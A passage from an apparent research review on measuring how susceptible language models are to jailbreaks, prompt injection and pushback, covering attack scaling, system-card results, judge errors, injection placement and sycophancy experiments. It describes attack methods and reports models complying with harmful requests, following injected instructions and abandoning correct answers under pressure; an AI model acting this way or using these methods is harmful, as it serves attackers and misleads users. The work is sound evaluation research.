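The subset test is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but those experiments used random variations. Halder and colleagues used text optimised to break the model, and Biroli says the trap model doesn't describe attacks that learn from earlier failures. Comparing curves with and without adversarial text can't distinguish the two explanations either, because such text makes the hardest request in the set easier to break, so the exponential stage would start earlier under Biroli's explanation too. If that request's success probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, the stage begins after about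 20 attempts instead of 10,000. Repeating the subset test with adversarial text in the prompt would be more informative. If there is a real minimum, the start of the exponential stage should settle at a fixed number of attempts as the researchers add requests.

Judge errors can also create a false minimum, because a judge that occasionally flags safe answers as jailbreaks will eventually record a success on every request. Human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the jailbreaks that Biroli's main judge reported for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under that judge, the exponential stage began at about 100 attempts. Under a stricter judge, with 79% agreement, it did not begin within the 10,000 attempts tested.

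Whichever theory is right, a model's average success rate doesn't determine how success grows with repeated attempts. With Biroli's fitted values, about 51% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would succeed within 10 attempts, compared with 39% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Within 100 attempts, Qwen's rate would be higher, at about 97% compared with 86% for Llama. The barriers vary more in Llama, so it has more easy requests and more very hard ones. Biroli adjusted the strength of the random variations separately for each model, so these figures don't rank the two fairly.

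### What the laboratories report

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. For prompt injection, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The figures below come from its card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, with the optional safeguards against prompt injection switched off. The last column shows the number of scenarios with at least one success that we would expect from the simple formula if all scenarios were equally hard.

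| Setting and attempts per scenario | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Computer use, 200 | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 |
| Browser use, 10 | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |
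| Browser use, 10 | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 21 |

In most rows, the successes cluster in a few vulnerable scenarios. All five successful attacks on Opus 5 in the computer-use test came from a single scenario. The figures also measure whole systems rather than single models. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as related to hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and every successful coding attack involved this handoff.

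A safeguard can greatly reduce the success rate per attempt while a persistent attacker can still succeed in every scenario. In a second coding test with a stronger attacker, 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Adding a safeguard that inspects incoming material cut the success rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. In the browser tests, with the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Each model faced 1,100 attempts, so the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3% per model.

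Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed in November.

OpenAI reports a robustness score, for which higher is better. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect prompt injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If this means that 2.87% of attempts succeed, the success rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 2.87%, if attacks always succeed on the same targets, to 95%, if all targets are equally vulnerable. The type of attack also matters. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks OpenAI already knew, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

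### Counting computation instead of attempts

The number of attempts doesn't measure the work behind each one, such as training the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger coding attacker for longer, and on more diverse attacks, than the earlier version. With the same 200 attempts per scenario, the success rate against Fable 5.1 rose from 9.26% to 56.87%.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL of them, so a 250-token answer from a model with 7 billion parameters costs 3.5 trillion, or 3.5 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the computation used by the attacked model, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. They then plot the share of requests broken against the average total, which gives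 a risk-compute curve. One summary of the curve is the computation needed to break half of the requests:

| Model | Gradient-based search | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 TFLOPs | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu3-8B, trained on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu3-8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31 | 21 |
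| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 | 45 | 25 |

"Not reached" means that the attack broke fewer than half of the requests within ten steps. For Tulu3, an open model with versions saved at each stage of training, the later stages reduced the compute needed for all three attacks. Extra safety training for Qwen3-4B slightly increased the compute needed to attack it with rewriting and templates, but made it much easier to break with gradient-based search. A model therefore has no single value for risk per TFLOP, even on one set of requests. In the safety-trained version, the compute needed also differed about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least.

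Larger models seem harder to attack partly because effort is measured in computation. Gradient-based search took 20 times as much computation on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one, but most of that increase arose because the larger model needs about 15 times as much computation to process each token. The larger model was also more resistant, since the share of requests broken within ten steps fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one. An attacker can avoid some of the computation by preparing the text on a small model. Text prepared on Qwen2.5-0.5B broke 15% of requests on Qwen3-8B, a share that levelled off early despite further computation.

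The second summary, average efficiency, is meant to measure the risk an attacker gains per TFLOP. It is useful when an attack never succeeds on half of the requests. On the Tulu3 version trained on example answers, rewriting gained seven times as much risk per TFLOP as gradient-based search, although neither reached 50%. But the published formula divides the area under the curve by the maximum computation, which gives an average risk with no unit. The reported values are in risk per TFLOP, so they must include another division by computation.

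The absolute compute figures are also doubtful. By the paper's own formula, its 8-billion-parameter judge would use 32 TFLOPs to assess one text of about 2,000 tokens. That is more than several of the totals in the table, so only the broad comparisons are safe to use.

More computation per request may not help an attacker much against recent models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), just over half of one automated attack's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at its first step, and few came after the third. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 used no repeated refinement. Repeated sampling shows the same pattern of diminishing returns.

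Time is another possible denominator, and it includes human effort, which FLOPs leave out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses two curves for the probability that an attacker succeeds after a given time, one with safeguards and one without. A simulation estimates yearly risk from these curves, the number of attackers, how long they persist and the expected damage from each success. If someone releases a jailbreak that works on every request, the simulated attackers keep their progress and continue at the faster, unprotected rate.

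### Counting surprise instead of tokens

Ten strange words are a larger input in bits than ten ordinary ones because less probable tokens carry more bits of surprise. A token with probability P, given the text before it, carries −log₂P bits, which is 1 bit if P is a half and about 10 bits if P is one in a thousand. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so text that averages 5 bits per token has a perplexity of 32.

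Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, calculate these probabilities from word counts and not from a language model:

P(token | previous token) = count of the pair ÷ count of the previous token

They counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of websites, books, papers and code, and adjusted the counts so that unseen pairs don't have zero probability. An input's perplexity is therefore the same whichever model it targets, and a researcher can look up which pairs raised it. Their threat model, which specifies what an attacker may do, limits perplexity to 38,276 in every window of eight tokens. That is 15.2 bits per pair, or about 107 bits for the seven pairs in a window. They also record the FLOPs used to produce each attack.

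We can measure susceptibility by dividing the change in behaviour by the text's total surprise in bits. Suppose two ten-token texts each add 3 to the log-odds of compliance, but one averages 5 bits per token and the other 15. Both add 0.3 per token, but the ordinary text adds 0.06 per bit, three times as much as the unusual text's 0.02.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models, with and without the perplexity limit. They adapted each attack to the limit, which otherwise filtered out the two strongest almost entirely. The best attack's average success rate fell from 89% to 82%, and that of gradient-based search from 28% to 24%. Rewriting by another model, which already produces fluent text, stayed at 13%. The best attack lost 19 percentage points on Llama-2-7B but only one on Llama-3.1-8B, so highly unusual text helped much more against some models than others. The best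 attack also used the fewest FLOPs of the five.

These drops are small partly because the limit is lenient. Boreiko and colleagues set it so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token would carry 15 bits if all were equally likely, which is slightly less than the limit allows. A lower limit would constrain attackers more but would also block more legitimate prompts.

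Bits per token and total bits can rank attacks in opposite orders. A many-shot attack of 32,000 tokens at 5 bits per token contains 160,000 bits, while a strange 20-token suffix at 15 bits per token contains 300. A perplexity filter is more likely to catch the suffix, even though it contains far less information in total. Neither measure accounts for meaning, so a harmless message full of product codes has more bits per token than a persuasive argument in plain English.

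## How can susceptibility be measured for refusal, prompt injection and giving way to pressure?

Susceptibility can be measured as the change in behaviour per unit of input for different kinds of failure, as long as the outcome, the unit and the control suit the behaviour. Adversarial text aimed at a model's refusals can be almost any length, so tokens are a sensible unit. Half of an injected instruction may do nothing, so the natural unit for prompt injection is the whole injected passage. When a user argues with a model, the natural unit is the conversational turn.

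| Behaviour | What to count | Unit | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Harmful requests the model carries out | 100 tokens of adversarial text | Neutral text of equal length in the same place |
| Ignoring injected instructions | Tasks in which the model does what the attacker wanted | One injected passage | The same document without the instruction |
| Keeping a correct answer | Correct answers the model abandons | One turn of pushback | A turn that asks for the answer again without disputing it |

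### A worked measurement for refusal

Suppose a model complies with 2% of a set of harmful requests at baseline, 12% after 200 tokens of adversarial text and 3% after 200 tokens of neutral text.

| Condition | Compliance | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 2% | −3.892 |
| After 200 neutral tokens | 3% | −3.476 |
| After 200 adversarial tokens | 12% | −1.992 |

The adversarial text raises the log-odds by 1.90, but neutral text of the same length raises them by 0.42. The difference is the effect of the content:

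net effect = (−1.992 + 3.476) ÷ 2 = 0.74 log-odds per 100 tokens

Without the neutral control, the slope would be 0.95 per 100 tokens, which is 28% too high. The baseline cancels out of the net effect, so the experiment's report should give both the 2% compliance with no added text and the net slope of 0.74 per 100 tokens between 0 and 200 tokens.

These percentages would be estimates from samples. With 500 different requests in each condition and one answer to each, the 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from about 0.45 to 1.03. With 100 requests, it runs from 0.09 to 1.39, which is too wide to rank two models. Nearly four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from the neutral condition, because compliance is rarest there, so extra samples would help most in that condition. Sampling the same request repeatedly shows how stable the model's answer is, but it can't replace testing more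 requests. Xu and colleagues list this stability among the things a single success rate hides. Even when no attack succeeds, the true rate may be above zero. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of defences against prompt injection, calculates that no successes in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%.

Testing a single length of text gives only an average slope. If the log-odds kept rising by 0.95 per 100 adversarial tokens, this model would reach its crossover point at about 410 tokens, but measured curves often flatten. The experiment should therefore include several lengths, such as 50, 100, 400 and 800 tokens, each with its own neutral control.

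Zhang and colleagues found that a single harm-related word can make refusal more likely, so neutral filler from a cookery book and neutral filler from a crime report may give different baselines. A second control could use the adversarial text's vocabulary without its argument.

For a change to activations, the equivalent control is a set of random vectors with the same norm as the chosen vector, added at the same layer and token positions. The set should be large, because Gu and colleagues' results varied widely between random seeds.

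### How judge errors distort the result

An automated judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some harmful answers, and it flags some safe ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how these mistakes change a measured rate. For compliance, their formula becomes

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

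where sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. When compliance is rare, nearly all answers are safe, and even a small false-alarm rate produces many of the apparent successes. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the worked example changes as follows:

| Condition | True compliance | Observed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 2% | 6.7% |
| After 200 neutral tokens | 3% | 7.6% |
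| After 200 adversarial tokens | 12% | 15.2% |

The judge's errors make the baseline look more than three times as high as it is and reduce the measured net effect from 0.74 to 0.39 log-odds per 100 tokens. The percentage-point gap between adversarial and neutral text shrinks less, from 9 points to 7.65, because the errors multiply every such gap by sensitivity minus false-alarm rate, which is 0.85 here.

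Researchers can reverse the distortion if they know the two error rates:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Researchers estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its labels with human labels on a calibration set. When compliance is rare, small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected result. If the researchers in this example put the false-alarm rate at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected net effect is 0.94, well above the true 0.74. Five false alarms in 100 safe answers are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so a calibration set of that size is much too small. Lee and colleagues' formula for the confidence interval weights uncertainty about the false-alarm rate by the square of the share of safe answers. When compliance is 3%, human labellers should therefore spend most of their time on safe answers.

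The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate in every condition, but an attack can change the judge's accuracy by distorting the style of the answers. Suppose true compliance is 3% after both neutral and adversarial text, but the judge's false-alarm rate is 5% after neutral text and 15% after adversarial text. The measured net effect would then be 0.47 log-odds per 100 tokens, when the true effect is zero.

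This concern is realistic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four widely used safety judges performed close to chance on average. Judges would typically do better than this, because another judge had already flagged every answer in the set as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to classify. But the result does apply to the answers that determine an attack's success rate. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, or 22% (the paper's text swaps this percentage with the one for harmless answers).

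The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, an attack that samples many answers fell from first place to last after this correction. Precision depends on how common compliance is, so each condition needs its own estimate. In the worked example, the judge's precision is 36% after neutral text and 71% after adversarial text.

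Adding judges helps less than one might expect. The paper found requests on which almost all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. A second judge helps find doubtful answers, but people still have to label a sample from each condition.

### Compliance round by round

In a conversation, an attacker adds text in rounds and can react to each refusal. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, scored every answer in such conversations, not just the final outcome. The study used a fine-tuned attacker model to test Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on five harmful objectives, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each pairing of model and objective. The same three models also served as judges, scoring each answer from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (complete, usable content).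 An answer counted as a jailbreak if its median score was at least 4.

Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Three did so in the first round, with the top score from every judge, and one in the second. The success rate was 20% in the first round, 8% (one in 12) among the conversations that reached the second, and zero in all later rounds. The average over the 112 rounds in which the attacker made an attempt is 3.6%, which doesn't match the rate in any round. Reporting the success rate for each round, among conversations not yet jailbroken, is more informative.

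In *ADVERSA*'s conversations without a jailbreak, scores varied early and settled between 1 and 2 by the later rounds. This conflicts with the steep decline in safe answers in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. *ADVERSA* is too small to resolve the conflict, since four successes in 15 conversations are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 52%. Its attacks may also have weakened as the conversations went on. In preliminary runs of 30 turns, the attacker gradually abandoned its objective after about 15 turns and began to copy the other model's friendly tone. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations and added an instruction against this drift, but the attacker still refused to attack in three rounds, all against Gemini. Counting those rounds as resistance would underestimate Gemini's susceptibility.

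The judges disagreed mostly about whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2, and agreed on all four jailbreaks. That is reassuring about this set, although the study didn't compare the judges with human labels. The disagreements also show why a slope in "points per round" would be hard to interpret. A step from 1 to 2 may be only a politer refusal, while a step from 3 to 4 gives the attacker usable detail. To measure a rate, it is better to track the share of answers that reach a threshold, such as 4.

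### Injected instructions

The clearest outcome to measure for prompt injection is an action. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the details of an action the agent took. This removes most of the problem of relying on a judge, since a program can check for the exact target.

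Each test placed one injected passage in the output of one of the agent's tools. Rashidi varied the tool's position in the sequence and ran 20 scenarios at each position with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Without an injection, the agent never took the attacker's action.

| Position of the injected output | Attack success rate | Runs that reached the injection | Successes among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
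| First | 60% | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Second | 20% | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 |
| Third | 10% | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| Fourth | 0% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

The attack success rate falls by two-thirds between the first and second positions, but among runs that reached the injection it falls only from 67% to 57%. Most of the overall drop came from agents that finished their task before they saw the passage. Researchers should therefore calculate the effect per injected passage using only the runs in which the model read it, and report the probability of reading it separately. Both numbers matter to someone deploying an agent, but only the effect per passage describes the model's response to hostile text. The counts at later positions are too small to show whether that response weakens.

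The baseline isn't always zero, because a model may do what an attacker wants without any attack. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) placed injections in long papers, CVs, code changes and email threads. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct approved 13% of the code changes with no attack, 34% with the simplest attack and 87% with the strongest, which are shifts of 1.2 and 3.8 in log-odds. For email summaries, the strongest attack raised success from 0% to 70%. This shift has no exact value in log-odds because the log-odds of zero are infinite. A common fix is to add half a success to each count, which gives a shift of about 6.1 with 100 documents but about 8.4 with 1,000 documents and the same percentages. Because the result depends on the number of documents, it is better to report the two rates and a lower limit on the shift.

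Position made much less difference in this benchmark, where attacks worked at the beginning, middle and end of documents. This is probably because a model reviewing a document receives all of it, while Rashidi's agent could stop early. The length of the surrounding text may not matter much either. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compared the lengths of 15 files with the success rates of injections placed in them, using GPT-5.4 as the agent. The correlation was −0.34 and not statistically significant, although 15 files are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

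A paired design removes differences between documents. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 scientific papers, once in the original version and once with a hidden instruction to review the paper favourably. For papers that had scored below 8 out of 10, they measured how often the score rose, how often it reached 8 and how often the criticism softened. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, they varied the instruction's position, its wording and the number of times it appeared, from one to nine. Varying the number is useful because each additional copy may shift the review by more or less than the first.

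Success rates also depend on wording, which limits how far any single figure can generalise. In Rashidi's tests, four phrasings of the same instruction succeeded between 25% and 75% of the time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found much lower rates for passages that people had placed on real web pages. Across 13 models, 3.9% were effective when the page arrived as plain text and 1.1% when it arrived as HTML. Models often failed to produce any usable output from HTML, so the lower figure isn't necessarily evidence of resistance. A test should record such failures separately.

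### Correct answers under pushback

Models sometimes change an answer when asked again, even if nobody disputes it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore measured the effect of pushback by comparison with a control that deletes the user's objection and keeps everything else identical. They varied the objection, the question and the format of the answer across about 760,000 replays with 11 commercial models. On some longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers in the control, and without that control these changes would have looked like effects of pressure.

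Even with this control, one turn of pushback isn't a uniform unit. When the user stated the opposite opinion about a moral question, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changing its answer rose by 25.5 percentage points and Haiku 4.5's by 13.1. When the user mildly disputed the answer without giving an opinion, the increases were 4.0 and 21.7 points, which reversed the ranking of the two models. The effect was also far larger where a model was already undecided. On the ten questions that divided Sonnet 5 most evenly, the opposing opinion changed its answer 91.7 points more often than the control did. Part of this is expected because an equal shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it starts near 50%.

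Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the baseline from the response directly. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a suggestion that a particular option was correct. The "gap" is the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one, in log-odds, and the "push" is how much the suggestion reduces it:

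push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

A push of 2 changes the answer if the gap was 1.5, but not if it was 3. Within each model, the gap was several times larger for firmly held answers than for loosely held ones, while the push differed by at most a factor of two or three. The push is therefore a fairly stable measure of the response to one suggestion. Training base models into assistants made the typical gap about two to twenty times larger, so the assistants often changed fewer answers even though the suggestion influenced them no less.

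Their most useful control mentioned an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B"). This had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that B was correct, so much of that effect came from simply mentioning the letter. A control that only matched the suggestion's length would have missed this.

Changing an answer under pressure is a failure only if the answer was right. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that two small models abandoned about 42% and 43% of their correct answers when challenged, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when a user disagreed, and it gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, whereas Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily. Susceptibility to pressure should therefore be measured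 by how many correct answers a model abandons, with the number of wrong answers it corrects reported alongside.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. Another model played a user with a false belief and chose each new argument based on the last reply. A conversation ended when the model under test asserted the false belief as its own. From their cumulative results on 100 factual questions, we can calculate the share of remaining conversations in which the model gave way at each stage. This calculation excludes conversations in which the model never gave the correct answer.

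| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |

The later percentages for Gemini are based on seven conversations or fewer. The answers that are easiest to overturn change first, as with repeated jailbreak attempts, and the firmer ones remain, so the general decline doesn't show that models become harder to sway as a conversation goes on. The effect of a turn also depends on what the user says. By turn 5, DeepSeek had collapsed on 50% of the questions against the adaptive user, but on only 20% with a fixed script.

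False alarms also add up over a long conversation. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of turns would report a false collapse in 22% of 25-turn conversations in which the model never gave way. Tang and colleagues compared their judge with a human on 100 turns, half of which the judge had labelled as collapses, and found 88% agreement. Even if every disagreement on the factual questions was a false alarm, only about 28% of the sampled collapses would be false, so most of the effect is probably real. Their tests varied the kind of pressure but never replaced it with 25 neutral turns, so they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of length. More turns don't always make models give way more often. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that pressure over several turns lowered the rate of giving way on most of its datasets and raised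 it on one.

### First-token probabilities and closed models

The probability that a model will comply is the sum of the probabilities of all the compliant answers it could write, and there are too many to add up. Even a researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can therefore often read only the probability of the first token.

How well the first token represents the answer depends on the task. Yao and colleagues let their models continue writing and found that the written letter matched the most probable one in at least 98.5% of cases, with two exceptions in which base models often wrote no letter at all. This is a favourable case because the letter is the whole answer. A reply to a harmful request, however, can open politely and then refuse, or open with a warning and then comply. If a model reasons before answering, its first token begins the reasoning rather than the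 answer.

Forcing a short answer can also change what the experiment measures. Huang and Zhang asked yes-or-no questions in two opposite phrasings and found that pressure often shifted models towards the word "no". In the largest shift on the moral questions, the share of "yes" answers fell by an average of 13 percentage points per phrasing. A researcher who asks only "Was the action wrong?" could mistake part of this shift towards "no" for a change in the model's moral judgement. Asking the question both ways helps, as does checking the first-token slope against complete answers at several amounts of input.

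Many commercial models return only text, so researchers estimate probabilities by sampling. Huang and Zhang sampled 21 answers to each moral question. When all 21 agreed, the model could still have had up to a 13% chance of giving the other answer. That range covers most of the compliance rates in the worked example. They also couldn't replay Gemini 3.1 Pro's hidden reasoning, so its second answer lacked some of the context behind its first.

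Outside researchers can measure a closed model's susceptibility per token, passage or turn, but not per unit of activation change, because they cannot access its activations. They therefore cannot measure a steering slope, the response to random changes of equal norm or the gradient that identifies the most dangerous direction.

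## Does measured susceptibility predict attack success?

A susceptibility score could help predict which of several models is most vulnerable, how a system prompt will change a model's vulnerability, which prompts will succeed against it, or whether a new kind of attack will work. Existing scores identify the most vulnerable models well and predict the success of familiar attacks fairly well, but they are less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Most measure how readily a model already gives in to attacks or which other models it resembles, and almost none measure how quickly its behaviour changes per unit of input.

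### Which model is more vulnerable

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted the jailbreak success rates of 79 models from a small number of test prompts. They sent the same m prompts to every model and used an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, to turn each response into a vector. They then calculated the distance between each pair of models:

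distance = √( Σ |difference between the two response vectors|² ÷ m )

where the sum runs over the prompts. A standard technique places the models on an eight-dimensional map that roughly preserves these distances. Helm and colleagues call this arrangement a behavioural geometry. They predict a new model's success rate from its position on the map and the known rates of the other models.

In each of 200 trials, they split the models at random into 50 with known success rates and 29 to predict. They then tried to find the models in the most vulnerable quarter, as judged on a pool of 2,622 prompts. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for guessing. With 50 prompts per new model, the map alone scored 0.87. Combining it with direct sampling, which counts how many of the 50 prompts succeeded, raised the score to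 0.94.

The combined method gave direct sampling 84% of the weight with 50 prompts, compared with 17% with one. Adding the map reduced the average error of direct sampling by 5.2 percentage points with 5 prompts, 2.4 with 10 and only 0.3 with 50. We would expect this from sampling error. If attacks on a model succeed half the time, the measured success rate has a standard error of 22 points with 5 prompts, so information about similar models helps a lot. With 50 prompts the standard error is 7 points, so there is much less error to correct.

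Helm and colleagues also tried the Rasch model from item response theory, a set of methods for scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty. Applied to jailbreaks, it amounts to

log-odds of success = weakness of the model − difficulty of the attack

This simple formula takes the difficulties from the 50 known models, then estimates the new model's weakness from its responses. With 10 or more prompts, it predicted success rates better than the map alone. With 5 prompts, its average error was 12.5 points, and combining it with the map and direct sampling lowered the error to 10.8. The Rasch model assumes that a given increase in difficulty lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount. Models can therefore differ only in level, and the comparison does not show whether letting them differ in slope would improve the predictions.

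The test prompts came from the same pool as the prompts that defined the true success rates, so these results don't show that the method can predict new kinds of attack. In a more demanding experiment, Helm and colleagues built maps from one category of request, such as adult content, and used them to predict success rates in other categories. The errors were always smaller than if they had assumed that every model was average. Even a map built from harmless prompts did about as well as one from a typical harmful category. The map therefore seems to capture a model's general way of responding, which could let developers screen models without harmful prompts, although all of the prompts came from one benchmark.

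### How a system prompt changes vulnerability

A model's place in such a ranking may depend on its system prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, changing only the system prompt for each model and attack. They used either no system prompt or one of five short personality descriptions, one for each of the Big Five personality traits. Without an attack, every model refused all 50 harmful requests in all six settings.

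In the most extreme case, an automated attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time with no system prompt and 58% of the time with a system prompt describing a conscientious person. That description tells the model to be disciplined and cautious, so a developer would have no reason to suspect it. It didn't change the success rate of a different attack on the same model, which stayed at 16%. Some prompts made models much safer. For example, a description of an agreeable person reduced one attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%.

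The jump from 2% to 58% doesn't generalise well. On two other sets of harmful requests, the same attack never succeeded against Llama-2-7B in any of the six settings. The simpler judge used in those tests can't explain the difference, because the jump on the original requests was also large when scored with that judge. The low starting point also depended on the sampling temperature. Park and colleagues used a temperature of zero, at which a model gives its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with no system prompt.

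Ordinary role prompts also had large effects. Park and colleagues took 15 from a public collection, including "Philosophy Tutor" and "Performance Engineer". Llama-2-13B's success rate was 14% with no system prompt and ranged from 4% to 64% with the role prompts. Llama-2-7B's was 2% with no system prompt and ranged from 10% to 86% with the role prompts. The correlation between the two models' rates across the 15 prompts, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.1, so a developer who tests a system prompt on one of these models would learn almost nothing about its effect on the other.

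To look for an internal predictor, Park and colleagues recorded Llama-2-13B's activations just before it answered each of the 50 requests in each setting. They labelled the 300 cases by whether the attack worked and trained a logistic regression to separate successes from failures. The regression's weights, w, define an axis, and each case has a position on it:

projection = w·h

where h is the vector of activations. The average projection in a setting correlated with the setting's attack success rate at 0.94 across the six settings. On the 15 new role prompts, the correlation was 0.61.

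The correlation of 0.94 is partly a result of how the axis was trained, since an axis trained to give successes higher values will tend to give higher averages to settings with more successes. With only six settings, its 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.54 to 0.99. The result on new prompts is a fairer test, but its interval is wide too, from 0.14 to 0.86. Park and colleagues don't claim that the axis causes attacks to succeed. The axis is also of limited use for forecasting, because calculating the projection requires running the attack prompt through the model, and a tester who has the prompt could let the model answer instead.

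Direct sampling doesn't have this problem, since the results of a few attacks can help predict the results of many others. Helm and colleagues applied their combined method to 100 system prompts for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80% across the system prompts. The method's score for finding the most vulnerable quarter of them was 0.62 with 5 test prompts and 0.86 with 50.

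Park and colleagues also propose a State Sensitivity Indicator, which summarises how much attack success varies between settings:

indicator = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of attack success rates across settings)

With no system prompt, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 90% on Llama-3.1-8B, but their indicators were 0.88 and 0.62. Llama-3.1-8B's vulnerability therefore depended much more on the setting. The indicator doesn't divide by how much the system prompt changed, so it isn't a rate. An unsafe model can also score high. Vicuna-7B scored 0.98 because the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time in every setting.

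### Which prompts succeed

Two models can be equally vulnerable on average but break on different prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this difference comes from chance during training in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 25 data recipes, each a particular selection of pretraining text. For each recipe, they took three models pretrained with different random seeds, then made two safety-trained versions of each, using the same safety training with different seeds. This produced 150 models, each with a billion parameters.

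They drew 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded the share that weren't refusals. They then compared models prompt by prompt, correcting the correlations for the noise from having only 20 answers per model to each prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | A prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model also does so on the other | A 10-to-20-point lead between attack templates reverses |
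|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% | 2% |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 61% | 25% |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 | 59% | 27% |

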